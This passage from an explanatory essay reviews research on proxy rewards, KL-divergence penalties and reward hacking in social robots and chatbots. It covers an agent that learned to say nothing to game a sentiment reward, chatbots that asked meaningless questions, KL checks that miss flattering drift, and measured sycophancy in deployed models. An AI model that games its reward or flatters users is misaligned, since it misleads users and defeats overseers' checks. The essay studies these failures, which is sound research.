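To use either one, designers need to estimate $r$, which requires measuring the true reward on some of the reference behaviour. This is easier than measuring it for every agent, since people could rate a sample of recorded moments once. But the guarantee is weak if the correlation is low. With $r=0.3$ and the same proxy gain, it holds only up to a divergence of 4.4, barely above the minimum of 4. The correlation between engagement and conversation quality may well be that low.

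The theorem also requires that the agent never does anything the reference never does. The recordings contain no laugh longer than three minutes, so if an agent produces one, the divergence is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The lack of a guaranteed gain doesn't show that an agent has failed. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there are cases where an agent could improve on both rewards but the theorem would never guarantee a gain. One of their constructions can be described as a conversation in which the user tells a story two-thirds of the time and is silent otherwise. During the story, human listeners pay attention half the time. Attention earns 1 on both rewards, while inattention earns −1 on the true reward and 0 on the proxy. During the silences, the true reward is 0 and the proxy is −1, whatever the listener does. The correlation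 between the two rewards is 0.5. An agent that always pays attention beats human listeners by 0.82 standard deviations of true reward, but the theorem only guarantees that it is no more than 0.60 standard deviations worse.

### Why similar actions are not enough

Theorem 5.1 applies to occupancy measures, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove in Theorem A.5 that no similar guarantee exists for action distributions. For any penalty that is an increasing function of an f-divergence between action distributions, they construct an environment and a correlated proxy where some policy beats the reference policy on the penalised objective but earns less true reward.

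The construction relies on a rare action with permanent consequences. Suppose that some users of a companion app are prone to compulsive use, which raises engagement and lowers well-being. In every exchange with such a user, the reference policy has a 0.001 probability of saying something that makes their use permanently compulsive, and the agent has a 0.002 probability. The KL divergence between the action distributions in that situation is only 0.0004. But if the designers look about a thousand exchanges ahead (a discount factor of 0.999), these users spend two-thirds of their time in compulsive use with the agent, compared with half with the reference policy.

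If the two probabilities are ten times smaller and the designers look ten times further ahead, the divergence between action distributions falls to about a tenth of its value, but the shares stay at a half and two-thirds. The penalty can therefore be arbitrarily small without reducing the harm. The distance between the occupancy measures stays the same, because they include the time spent in each condition.

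The environment in this theorem is chosen to defeat a given penalty, so the theorem doesn't show that comparing actions fails everywhere. Comparing actions worked well in the traffic simulation.

The distinction often disappears for chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a chatbot on a reward model, which predicts how people would rate its answers, usually with a KL penalty for departing from an earlier version of the chatbot. Each run is normally one prompt, one answer and one score. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two divergences are equal in this case, because the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. For KL divergence, this holds even if each word counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of words leads to any given text. The two divergences are no longer equal once users reply or the chatbot uses tools with unpredictable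 results, as in a companion app.

### Rare behaviour with enormous proxy rewards

Comparing occupancy measures doesn't rule out every failure of a proxy reward if the divergence is KL. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error, and prove that the outcome of optimising the proxy depends on the tails of the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

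Suppose the probability of a proxy reward above $t$ is $t^{-2}$ under the reference, for $t$ of at least 1 (a Pareto distribution). Rewards above a million then occur once in $10^{12}$ runs. Now suppose an agent behaves like the reference in 99.9% of runs and gets rewards above a million in the other 0.1%. Its average proxy reward is higher than the reference's by at least

$$0.001\times 10^6=1{,}000$$

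or slightly less once the small loss from the other runs is included. If it keeps the relative frequencies of the rewards above a million, as in the proof, the gain is about 2,000. Its KL divergence from the reference is at most

$$0.001\times\log 10^{12}\approx 0.028$$

and the exact value is about 0.020. Moving further into the tail makes the trade even better. With a threshold of $10^9$ and a probability of 0.00001, the proxy gain is about 10,000 and the divergence is at most 0.0004.

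This works because raising an event's probability from $q$ to $p$ adds roughly $p\log(p/q)$ to the KL divergence, and the logarithm grows slowly as the event gets rarer. A heavy-tailed reward grows faster than that term, but a light-tailed one doesn't, and Kwa and colleagues show that the possible gain then shrinks to zero along with the divergence. If the proxy reward has a normal distribution, a KL divergence of 0.02 allows a gain of at most 0.2 standard deviations.

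The word "catastrophic" is a little misleading. Kwa and colleagues use it for cases where the proxy reward becomes very high but the true utility is no better than the reference's. If the true objective is bounded, Pinsker's inequality limits the damage in the Pareto example to about 10% of the scale. The actual limit is 0.1%, because the agent departs from the reference in only 0.1% of runs. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens in those runs. If they are conversations that harm the user, a service with a million conversations a day would produce a thousand harmful ones daily. If the true objective has no lower limit, Pinsker's inequality does not limit the damage.

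Chi-squared divergence detects this agent easily because it divides by the reference probability of $10^{-12}$, which gives a value of about a million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the proxy reward for a class of tails that includes many heavy ones. Rényi divergence is a family that includes $\log(1+\chi^2)$ and, as a limiting case, KL divergence. In the paper's experiments, Rényi divergence kept the proxy closer to the true reward than KL divergence did. The proof doesn't cover the Pareto tail, which is heavier than any in its class. Theorem 5.1 doesn't cover the Pareto example either, because the proxy reward has infinite variance under the reference.

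The simplest protection is a proxy reward with an upper limit. The laughing robot's reward had one because it counted events in a 15-second window, which can hold only so many. Time spent with an app has no such natural limit and could be heavy-tailed, though designers can cap it. Kwa and colleagues warn that capping a reward can cause its own problems when the true objective is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

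### Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. The evidence was clearest for Starling 7B-alpha, whose scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts were roughly normally distributed. It was less clear whether its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or pieces of words) had light tails.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The best one scored about 2.2, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. They found nothing in these models that resembled the Pareto example, though they acknowledge that a better search might find something worse.

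Light tails alone don't make a proxy safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty eventually raises true utility without limit if true utility is unbounded, and if utility and the proxy's error are light-tailed and independent of each other. They think independence fails in practice. Earlier work found that true performance falls when chatbots train too long against small reward models, which shouldn't happen if the errors are independent and light-tailed.

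They give an example of how much it can matter when the proxy's error depends on true quality. Suppose true quality has a standard normal distribution. The proxy adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of average quality, and has no error for all other answers. The proxy is then right on average at every level of quality. But if an agent only gives answers above some proxy score, the average quality of its answers falls back to that of the reference as the required score rises, because nearly all the highest scores belong to answers of near-average quality with large positive errors.

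Training may also fail to find the low-KL policies in the heavy-tailed result, which are only one family of high scorers. Kwa and colleagues think an agent under an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to increase its proxy reward and KL divergence together, which could still allow true utility to increase. They are more worried about a fixed limit on KL. Once an agent reaches the limit, it can raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can leave more of the permitted KL for them by letting its other answers get worse.

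### Closeness to a learned imitation of people

The theorems so far assume that the reference, the distribution of human behaviour, is known. To penalise departures from it, a designer needs the probability that people would take any given action in any situation, and recordings of human behaviour don't supply that. Designers usually substitute a model trained to imitate people, such as a language model trained on human text. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to such a model while behaving very differently from the people the model imitates.

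KL divergences don't obey a triangle inequality, so two of them can be small while the third is large. For example, suppose people never insult a user, the imitation does so with probability 0.005, and the agent behaves exactly like the imitation. The agent's divergence from the imitation is zero. The divergence of people from the imitation is about 0.005, which would count as excellent training because imitation learning tries to minimise that number. But the divergence of the agent from people is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something people never do.

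New situations make this worse. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how a person behaves and gives more weight to simpler ones. One hypothesis is that the person always behaves as recorded. Another is that the person does so only until some event that has never happened before, then maximises the reward. Both fit the recordings equally well, so the imitator must give the second some probability. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, that probability isn't very small.

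An agent can exploit this by waiting for the event and then following the second hypothesis. The resulting KL divergence is at most roughly the length of the extra description. If that description takes 20 bits, for example, the total divergence is about 14 nats, however long the agent goes on maximising the reward.

More recordings help very little, because they only use up the simplest new events. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

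### A teacher that stopped talking

No real system is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether something similar happens with a language model. They used the base version of Mixtral, a model trained only to predict text, to write a conversation between a teacher and a student. The agent wrote the teacher's lines. A separate sentiment model rated how positive the student's replies were on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral to either 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens.

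With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing so that more empty replies would fit. It used most of its budget in the first few turns, because Mixtral itself predicts more silences once the conversation contains several. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of its budget on the same strategy and had moderate success.

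GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the untrained model's teaching better than the 20-nat agents' in 88.7% of cases and better than the 10-nat agents' in 84.7%. These results come from six trained agents; Cohen and colleagues discarded a seventh that had not learned to earn much reward.

They argue that the agent was further from people than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough to make something that happens in one conversation in 22,000 happen every time. They doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." This is a plausible judgement, but they didn't compare the agent with recordings of teachers. Anyone with such recordings could check it by counting the teacher's empty turns.

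Lengthening the conversation under the same total budget lowers the average KL divergence per token, but it didn't make the agent talk more. Empty turns were about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence rather than the average per token. They describe their limits as fairly tight, but even the lower one is five times the value at which Pinsker's inequality stops giving any information, so the inequality doesn't rule out what the agent did.

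The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem explains the danger by saying that some behaviour is simple because it maximises the reward. Silence was simple and scored well, but its simplicity had a different source. Mixtral is also a much weaker predictor than the ideal imitator. The argument requires an imitator good enough to give unlikely possibilities some probability, so it may apply more to better models.

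### An imitation that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps every hypothesis about the person that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. For example, if one hypothesis gives laughing a probability of 0.3 and staying quiet 0.7, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the imitator laughs with probability 0.1 and stays quiet with probability 0.7. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks a person what to do.

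The imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, as long as the correct hypothesis is among those it keeps. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so any limit on its divergence from the imitator also applies to its divergence from the person. If the person would never take an action, an agent with a finite divergence from the imitator won't either.

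Nobody has tested this on a language model, because the imitator would take far too much computation to run and there is no established way to approximate it. An agent trained this way would also sometimes have to stop and ask, though the probability of asking tends to fall as it learns. Cohen and colleagues add that any penalty for inhuman behaviour could hold back an agent that could otherwise do better than people.

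### KL divergence as a warning signal

Despite these results, developers monitor KL divergence during training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. It also notes that the amount of divergence varies greatly between training methods. Changing the model's parameters produces much more divergence than generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, so a threshold that suits one method would be wrong for another.

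A high divergence can also accompany good results. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes two agents trained without a KL penalty. Both ended up far from the reference, but the one trained with an ordinary reward model performed badly, while the one whose reward model was adjusted so that it didn't overrate unfamiliar answers performed well. A check based on KL divergence would have flagged both.

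The agent's performance also depends on the quality of the reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a divergence penalty needs either a reasonably good reference policy or a reasonably good proxy. If neither is reasonably good, a strong penalty keeps the agent's performance close to the reference's, and a weak one lets the agent exploit the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the reference is nearly optimal and Theorem 5.1 guarantees that the agent does no worse than the reference, the agent is nearly optimal too.

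Low values are not conclusive either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that chatbots routinely over-optimise their reward models even under strict KL limits. According to the paper, KL tracking is suitable for detecting a general collapse in behaviour but poor at detecting narrow changes, such as a more flattering tone, because they barely affect the total.

KL divergence also doesn't show in which direction an agent differs from the reference. For example, suppose the reference agrees with a user's mistaken claim half the time. An agent that agrees 90% of the time and one that agrees 10% of the time both have a KL divergence of 0.37 from the reference on that choice, although the first flatters users and the second corrects them. Telling them apart requires measuring how often each agent agrees with false claims.

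## Whether people notice what the statistics flag

A divergence measures how unusual an agent's behaviour is, but not whether people mind it. Nobody rated the three-minute laugh, but researchers have asked people what they thought of other trained agents. Several of these studies give enough detail to work out what a comparison of behaviour statistics would have found.

### Nods of the right length at the wrong moment

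Murray, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Backchanneling Behaviors for a Social Robot via Data Augmentation*, trained a robot to nod while someone talks to it. They first recorded 84 video conversations among 12 people. In each, one person talked for a minute or two while the other listened. The listeners nodded 21.5% of the time on average. They then trained a neural network to decide whether the robot should nod, based on the last two seconds of the speaker's pitch, sound spectrum and head position.

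For the user study, 102 people talked to an animated robot on a screen, because the pandemic ruled out a physical one. Each person spoke to three versions of it, for one or two minutes each:

- The learned version nodded whenever the network gave nodding a probability above 50%.
- The rule-based version nodded shortly after a stretch of low pitch in the speaker's voice.
- The random version ignored the speaker. It drew the length of each nod from a normal distribution fitted to the recorded nods, and the wait before the next one from an exponential distribution fitted to the recorded waits.

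The random version is built to nod for about as long as people do and to spend about the same share of its time nodding. A histogram of its nod lengths or waits would therefore diverge little from the recordings, apart from any misfit between the two fitted curves and the data. However, its nods are unrelated to what the speaker is doing.

People noticed this within a couple of minutes. They rated the learned version significantly higher than the random one for nodding and listening skill, and judged that it nodded at the wrong time or missed a chance to nod significantly less often. Its lead over the rule-based version was not significant. Ratings of how close or comfortable the conversation felt did not differ significantly between any of the three. When participants had to choose the best listener, they most often picked the learned version. Some could not tell the versions apart, and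 one found talking to the robot "dehumanizing".

So the ratings revealed a fault in timing that the marginal statistics would have missed. A conditional comparison should do better, but the obvious one might not have helped much here. Murray and colleagues also compared the network's nods with the recorded listeners' nods, moment by moment. For speakers absent from its training data, the listener was nodding during only 23% of the time that the network nodded. Listeners nod 21.5% of the time, so nodding at random would have scored nearly as well. The network's overall accuracy was 64%, while a robot that never nodded would have been right about 78% of the time.

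This test is harsh because, as in GLARE's evaluation, it counts an acceptable response as an error if the one recorded listener did something else. Comparing the learned version with several listeners to the same speaker would show which errors were acceptable alternatives, since the moments when most of them nod are presumably the ones that matter.

Another possible explanation is that the random version's waits differed slightly from people's. Under an exponential distribution the shortest waits are the most likely, so the robot would sometimes have finished a nod and started another almost at once. In other experiments, observers have given fairly good ratings to random backchannels whose waits follow an Erlang distribution, which makes very short waits rarer. If so, a finer comparison of the waits might have revealed the problem.

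### Timing, type and quantity

Poppe, Truong and Heylen (2011), in *Backchannels*, changed one feature of a listener's behaviour at a time. Participants watched a video of a real speaker next to an animated listener and rated how human-like the listener's backchannels were. They gave higher ratings when the backchannels had the same type and timing as a real listener's than when the type was different (a nod in place of a vocalisation, for example) or the timing was random. The number of backchannels also affected the ratings. Participants also pressed keys to judge individual backchannels, and found nods appropriate more often than vocalisations.

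Moving every backchannel to a random time does not change their number or type, so comparing the marginal distributions of those two statistics could not have distinguished the versions that the raters told apart.

The raters here watched someone else's conversation. *Perceptual evaluation of backchannel strategies for artificial listeners* also asked observers to judge videos, with one rating for each of the speaker's turns. Observers can compare many versions of the same conversation, which makes small differences easier to detect. But a badly timed nod can interrupt the speaker's train of thought, which observers don't experience.

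*The effect of multiple modalities on the perception of a listening agent* uses a method in which the speaker rates the listener during the conversation. As the speaker talks, a person and an algorithm each determine when to give a backchannel. An animated listener follows one of them, and the software switches between the two at random intervals. The speaker presses a button whenever the listener's behaviour doesn't seem human. Because the animation can make the same movements in both cases, the speaker can judge only features such as the quantity and timing of the backchannels.

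Button presses are timestamped, unlike answers to a questionnaire at the end, so a researcher could check whether speakers press the button when a behaviour statistic is unusual. If they also press it often while the human is in control, some of what they object to is ordinary human behaviour.

*Backchannel Behavior Influences the Perceived Personality of Human and Artificial Communication Partners* notes that listeners differ considerably in the timing, frequency and type of their feedback. It also suggests that a tutor helping someone learn a skill may need to give more supportive signals than a system that gives legal advice. A good tutor could therefore give far more of these signals than the average listener, and a good legal adviser far fewer.

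### A robot head trained for engagement

In *Training socially engaging robots*, the group that built the laughing agents used offline reinforcement learning to train an agent to engage people by nodding and smiling, and ran it on an expressive robot head. Participants played a story-shaping game with the robot. The researchers computed each participant's engagement from mutual gaze, adjacency pairs and backchannels, and also collected the participants' opinions. They concluded that both kinds of evidence strongly supported the method as a step towards socially acceptable backchannels.

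The trial fills a gap left by the 2019 studies, but its engagement measure uses the same kinds of signal that the group had used as a reward. A high value shows that the robot can raise its proxy reward with real people, but it is not independent evidence that they enjoyed the game. Someone might smile back at a smiling robot out of politeness, or because the robot is behaving oddly. The participants' opinions are better evidence of enjoyment because the robot was not trained on them.

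A companion demonstration by Hussain, Erzin and colleagues (2020), *Backchannel Generation with Batch RL*, suggests how to collect ratings and divergences for the same behaviour. They replaced one of the two actors in an IEMOCAP recording with an animated robot, whose nods and smiles came from a trained policy. They did this for three policies, including NFQ and a deep Q-network. Raters could score such videos alongside one in which the animation copies the original actor. With enough policies, researchers could test whether those with a higher divergence from the actors get lower ratings.

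### A sculpture that visitors liked more when it departed from its script

Some agents have no human counterpart. *Learning to Engage with Interactive Systems* (Meng, Lin and colleagues, 2019) describes work with a sculpture that hung over visitors at the Royal Ontario Museum in Toronto. It had 24 clusters of moving fronds, vibrating flaps and lights, each with an infrared sensor that detected how close the nearest visitor was. The architects had scripted it so that when someone approached a sensor, the nearest cluster lit up and moved, and the reaction then spread to neighbouring clusters.

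The learning agent kept the architects' script but could change 11 of its settings, within limits. For example, the script took 1.5 seconds to bring a light to full brightness, and the agent could choose anything from zero to five seconds. The agent's reward, a proxy for visitors' engagement, was the sum of the sensor readings, which rose when more people stood under the sculpture or when someone reached towards it.

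The agent and the script alternated for about three weeks, each running for roughly 15 hours in total. About the same number of people were in the room under both, but close interaction (a hand or head within 35 centimetres of a sensor) was on average nearly twice as high under the agent. The combined sensor readings were also higher on average under the agent, though they differed noticeably only in the busiest quarter of minutes.

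Visitors rated the sculpture from 1 to 5 in a questionnaire. Likeability averaged 4.48 among 15 people who had seen the learned behaviour and 4.09 among 14 who had seen the script. The two groups did not differ significantly in how human-like, lively, intelligent or safe they found the sculpture.

The difference in likeability is weak evidence. Meng and colleagues report a t-statistic of 1.69 with 25 degrees of freedom and a one-sided p-value of 0.05. A two-sided test gives about 0.10. They also tested four other scales, which made at least one result like this more likely than with a single test.

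It is also unclear whether learning caused the increase in interaction. The agent was still using a wide range of settings at the end, and there was no comparison with settings chosen at random. Visitors may have preferred the agent's variety to the script, which always used the same values.

The script is the natural reference for comparing statistics here. Some of the agent's settings resembled the script's, but others made the sculpture slower and smoother or much more abrupt. At one point the lights raced back and forth, which reminded the researchers of a thunderstorm. The script never varied the settings, so the KL divergence of the agent's settings from the script's is infinite. Yet there is no sign that visitors liked the sculpture less, so a check against the script would have raised a false alarm.

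This large departure did no harm, probably because the designers had limited the agent to settings they expected to work, as with the mall robot's six speaking styles. Within such limits, distance from the script is a weak indicator of quality. An agent that controlled all 192 lights and motors directly would have had far more ways to annoy people. The researchers briefly tried two agents like that, but only seven visitors who saw them filled in the questionnaire.

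### Chatbots trained on their users' replies

The clearest case of ratings falling while the proxy reward rises comes from two early papers on chatbots. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained chatbots offline on signals in users' replies. The second paper is *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, by Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020).

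They first put more than 40 chatbots online and collected conversations with volunteers and paid workers. The 2019 chatbots learned from about 14,000 exchanges and the 2020 ones from about 45,000. The reward for a reply was a weighted sum of signals.

| Signal | Weight in 2019 | Weight in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment in the user's reply | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Sentiment that improves during the conversation | 0.14 | – |
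| Laughter typed by the user | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Number of words the user types | 0.15 | – |
| Length of the conversation | 0.12 | – |
| Similarity between the user's message and the chatbot's reply | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Questions asked by the chatbot | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Positive sentiment in the chatbot's reply | – | 0.10 |
| Lack of repetition by the chatbot | – | 0.30 |

Each signal had some justification. For example, psychologists have linked shared laughter to solidarity and questions to good listening. For the 2020 version, the researchers also computed 30 candidate signals and looked for ones that were higher in replies users had voted up than in replies they had voted down. Conversation length, a common measure of engagement, failed this test.

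#### What happened without a penalty

The chatbots started as language models trained on film dialogue and Reddit conversations. Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning moved them away from that starting point quickly and continuously. The 2019 chatbot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens. It gained half a point for a question word such as "where" and half a point for a question mark, so a meaningless question could still score a full point. One of its questions was "where did you say to me?"

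A simple statistic would have caught this. Suppose people ask a question in 30% of their messages, and that messages are independent. Ten messages in a row would then all contain a question about six times in a million. The lengths would be even easier to flag, because people's messages vary in length.

With a KL penalty, the chatbots wrote more normal sentences and became polite and cheerful, telling users they were happy to meet them or hoped they would have a great day. Chatbots trained only on the reward for making users laugh also became extremely supportive and cheerful, perhaps because supportive messages came before laughter in the recordings. Counting set phrases such as "you're not alone" revealed the change, but the researchers chose the phrases only after they had seen the change.

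#### What users thought of them

Paid workers chatted with each bot and then rated its quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7, so the total runs from 5 to 35. The 2019 study had 90 workers and required at least three turns, while the 2020 study had 80 and required six. The two studies started from different language models. The last column shows how strongly each 2020 chatbot drew the rewarded reactions from users, in standard deviations from the average.

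| Chatbot | Total rating, 2019 | Total rating, 2020 | Rewarded reactions, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.59 | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning, no KL penalty | 11.91 | 8.70 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 13.98 | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| Ψ-learning with KL penalty | 14.67 | 11.30 | 0.25 |

Ψ-learning is a version of Q-learning that replaces the maximum over possible next words with a smoother average, which makes overestimates less likely. The rating of 18.59 comes from the 2020 paper, which reprints the 2019 ratings and adds one for the original model. Jaques and colleagues describe this as a replication with a different starting model, but the trained chatbots' ratings are identical to those from 2019, so they don't count as a second sample.

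Divergence and ratings agree at a coarse level. The chatbot that drifted furthest from the language model got lower ratings than those kept close to it, and the language model got the highest. Had the designers used divergence to choose between training with and without a penalty, they would have chosen correctly.

But no trained chatbot did as well as the model it started from. The 2020 chatbot with the strongest rewarded reactions, at 0.25, had a total rating 4.73 points below the original's. If we treat the ratings as the true objective, this looks like reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, even with a KL penalty. The signals had also passed a test for correlation with users' votes, the kind of check a careful designer would make.

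The 2019 results were similar. Among the ten best conversations for each chatbot, Q-learning with a KL penalty earned the most reward overall and drew the most words from users, but raters gave Ψ-learning a higher total rating. The researchers concluded that the reward was an imperfect proxy for human judgements of quality.

#### Repetition

The separate ratings help explain the fall. In the 2020 study, the original model scored 4.05 for diversity and Q-learning with a penalty scored 2.65. Q-learning without a penalty scored 1.15, so nearly everyone must have given it the lowest possible mark. The two Q-learning versions scored almost the same for fluency, 2.88 with the penalty and 2.85 without it. The users seem to have minded the repetition more than the strange grammar.

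An automatic measure also showed that all of the trained chatbots repeated themselves more than the original did, even though 30% of the reward was for avoiding repetition. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the chatbots had narrowed their output to a few kinds of conversation that earned high rewards in a small dataset.

High diversity did not guarantee a high total rating, however. Another method, which sampled words from the language model and kept the ones with the highest estimated reward, scored 3.22 for diversity but only 1.49 for fluency. Its replies were varied because they were close to random. A designer who looked only at a repetition statistic would have preferred it to every other trained chatbot in the main comparison, yet its total rating of 10.17 was lower than that of either chatbot with a KL penalty.

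The researchers also trained eight chatbots, each on one kind of signal and all with a KL penalty. The one trained to avoid repetition had the highest total rating, 15.48, which is statistically indistinguishable from the original model's 16.03. The one trained to sound positive had the lowest, 12.05, although it drew the strongest rewarded reactions. Across the eight chatbots, the correlation between rewarded reactions and total rating is −0.23. With so few chatbots, this is not distinguishable from zero, but it does not support the idea that eliciting happy replies makes a better conversation.

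People may reply warmly to a cheerful chatbot out of politeness, then give it a low rating when asked. If a chatbot flatters its users, they may both reply warmly and rate it highly, so neither signal reveals the problem.

#### What came of this approach

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The original 2020 model had 76.6 million parameters and could read only the last five utterances, and users rated its quality 2.65 out of 7. Modern chatbots write fluently with or without reinforcement learning, so a designer can't expect a faulty reward to produce broken sentences.

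Developers kept the KL penalty in RLHF but changed the rewards. They mostly turned to people's explicit judgements, whereas Jaques and colleagues had argued for signals in users' replies because users rarely voted. Some developers still use implicit signals, such as Meta with its classifier for predicting return visits.

### What a few minutes of conversation can't reveal

In the nodding study, people rated each robot after talking to it for a minute or two. People rating the chatbots could stop after a few turns, and museum visitors were passing through an exhibition. Ratings from such short interactions can reveal constant faults, such as nods with no connection to the speaker or a question in every message. They are much less suited to detecting rare faults or habits that become tiresome over time.

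A robot might laugh once a minute, as the recorded actors did, with one laugh in 3,800 lasting three minutes. If 102 people each talk to it for two minutes, they hear about 204 laughs in total, and the chance that any of them hears a three-minute laugh is about 5%. Even if one person does and rates the robot 1 out of 5 instead of 5, the average rating falls by only 0.04. A family that talks to the robot for an hour a day would hear a three-minute laugh about once every two months.

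If the designers generate 100,000 laughs, about 26 should last three minutes. They can use length to find these unusual laughs and then ask raters to judge them, rather than rely on a rater hearing one by chance.

Habits are harder to notice, because each instance is harmless. If a chatbot picks one of 20 friendly openings at random for each conversation, a rater who talks to it once hears a pleasant greeting. Someone who talks to it once a day has a better than even chance of hearing a repeat by the sixth day, and within a few months will know most of the openings by heart. These long-term users are the ones that designers of companion robots and chatbots care about.

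A behaviour statistic detects this repetition only if it is measured over the right span of time. In data pooled from many first conversations, the chatbot's 20 openings might look as varied as people's. The comparison would have to measure how often the agent repeats itself to the same user over many conversations, and how often two people who know each other repeat themselves to each other. Recordings for this comparison are much harder to get than ten hours of recorded actors.

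Later ratings would help, but users who find an agent annoying tend to stop using it, so a survey after two months mostly reaches those who didn't mind. Researchers would also need to contact the people who left. A low rating after two minutes doesn't prove that the behaviour would bother people in the long run, since a robot that seems strange on the first day may seem normal after a week.

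## Deployed chatbots compared with human writing and advice

Commercial chatbots talk to hundreds of millions of people, so researchers have far more behaviour to measure than they had for a robot that nods. They have found large differences between chatbots and people in both advice and vocabulary. But the researchers usually didn't train the chatbots, so these differences are easier to measure than to explain.

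### Approval as a proxy reward

A chatbot starts as a base model, a network trained only to continue text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers first train this model on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Some developers skip the reinforcement learning and train directly on pairs of answers that people have compared, a method called direct preference optimization.

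People's approval of an answer is a proxy for whether it helps them. It is often a good proxy, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly may like hearing that they didn't, even if they did. They can also give a thumbs-up within seconds, long before anyone knows what happens to the friendship.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

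Sycophancy is the usual name for a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots endorse something the user has done or plans to do. They tested 11 models, four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and seven with publicly available weights from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. They used three sets of questions:

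- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each paired with a human reply. Columnists wrote 39 of the replies, and the rest are top-rated comments from Reddit.
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In every post chosen, the verdict went against the person asking.
- 6,560 statements in which people describe questionable acts of their own, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

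Their behaviour statistic is the action endorsement rate:

$$\frac{\text{replies that explicitly endorse the action}}{\text{replies that explicitly endorse it}+\text{replies that explicitly do not}}$$

On the advice requests, the rate was 39% for people and averaged 87% for the models, ranging from 77% to 94%. Cheng and colleagues describe the models' rate as 48% higher, meaning 48 percentage points, which makes it more than twice the human rate. The models also sided with the user in 51% of the Reddit disputes and endorsed 47% of the questionable acts. The set of questionable acts has no human replies, so the 47% can't be compared with a human rate.

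Most replies take no explicit position, and the endorsement rate excludes them. The preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the counts needed to include them. The table shows the results for people and five of the models on the advice requests.

| | Endorses | Does not endorse | No explicit position | Endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.3% | 19.2% | 68.5% | 39.1% |
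| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 1.8% | 78.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5 | 39.3% | 3.9% | 56.7% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.3% | 5.0% | 76.7% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 2.4% | 57.9% | 94.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 11.0% | 3.2% | 85.8% | 77.2% |

Mistral-7B endorsed users in a slightly smaller share of its replies than people did. Its endorsement rate, which counts only replies that endorse or object, was still nearly twice theirs because it hardly ever objected. People openly objected in 19% of their replies, and none of the 11 models did so in more than about 7%. For several models, then, the gap in endorsement rates comes mostly from fewer objections and only partly from more endorsements.

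Leaving out the neutral replies also inflates the divergence. GPT-4o's KL divergence from people is 0.60 without them and 0.15 with them as a third category. The data-processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because discarding observations is not a transformation of the full record. With three categories, the divergence of people from GPT-4o is 0.30, twice that of GPT-4o from people, because GPT-4o so rarely objects.

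Cheng and colleagues left these replies out because they were hard to label consistently. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and the team checked its labels against those of two human annotators. The annotators agreed with each other 84% of the time on whether a reply explicitly endorsed the action, but only 49% of the time when they also had to separate implicit endorsement from neutrality. The table avoids most of that disagreement by merging those two categories.

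They ran the models between March and August 2025. Developers have released many newer ones since, and those may behave differently.

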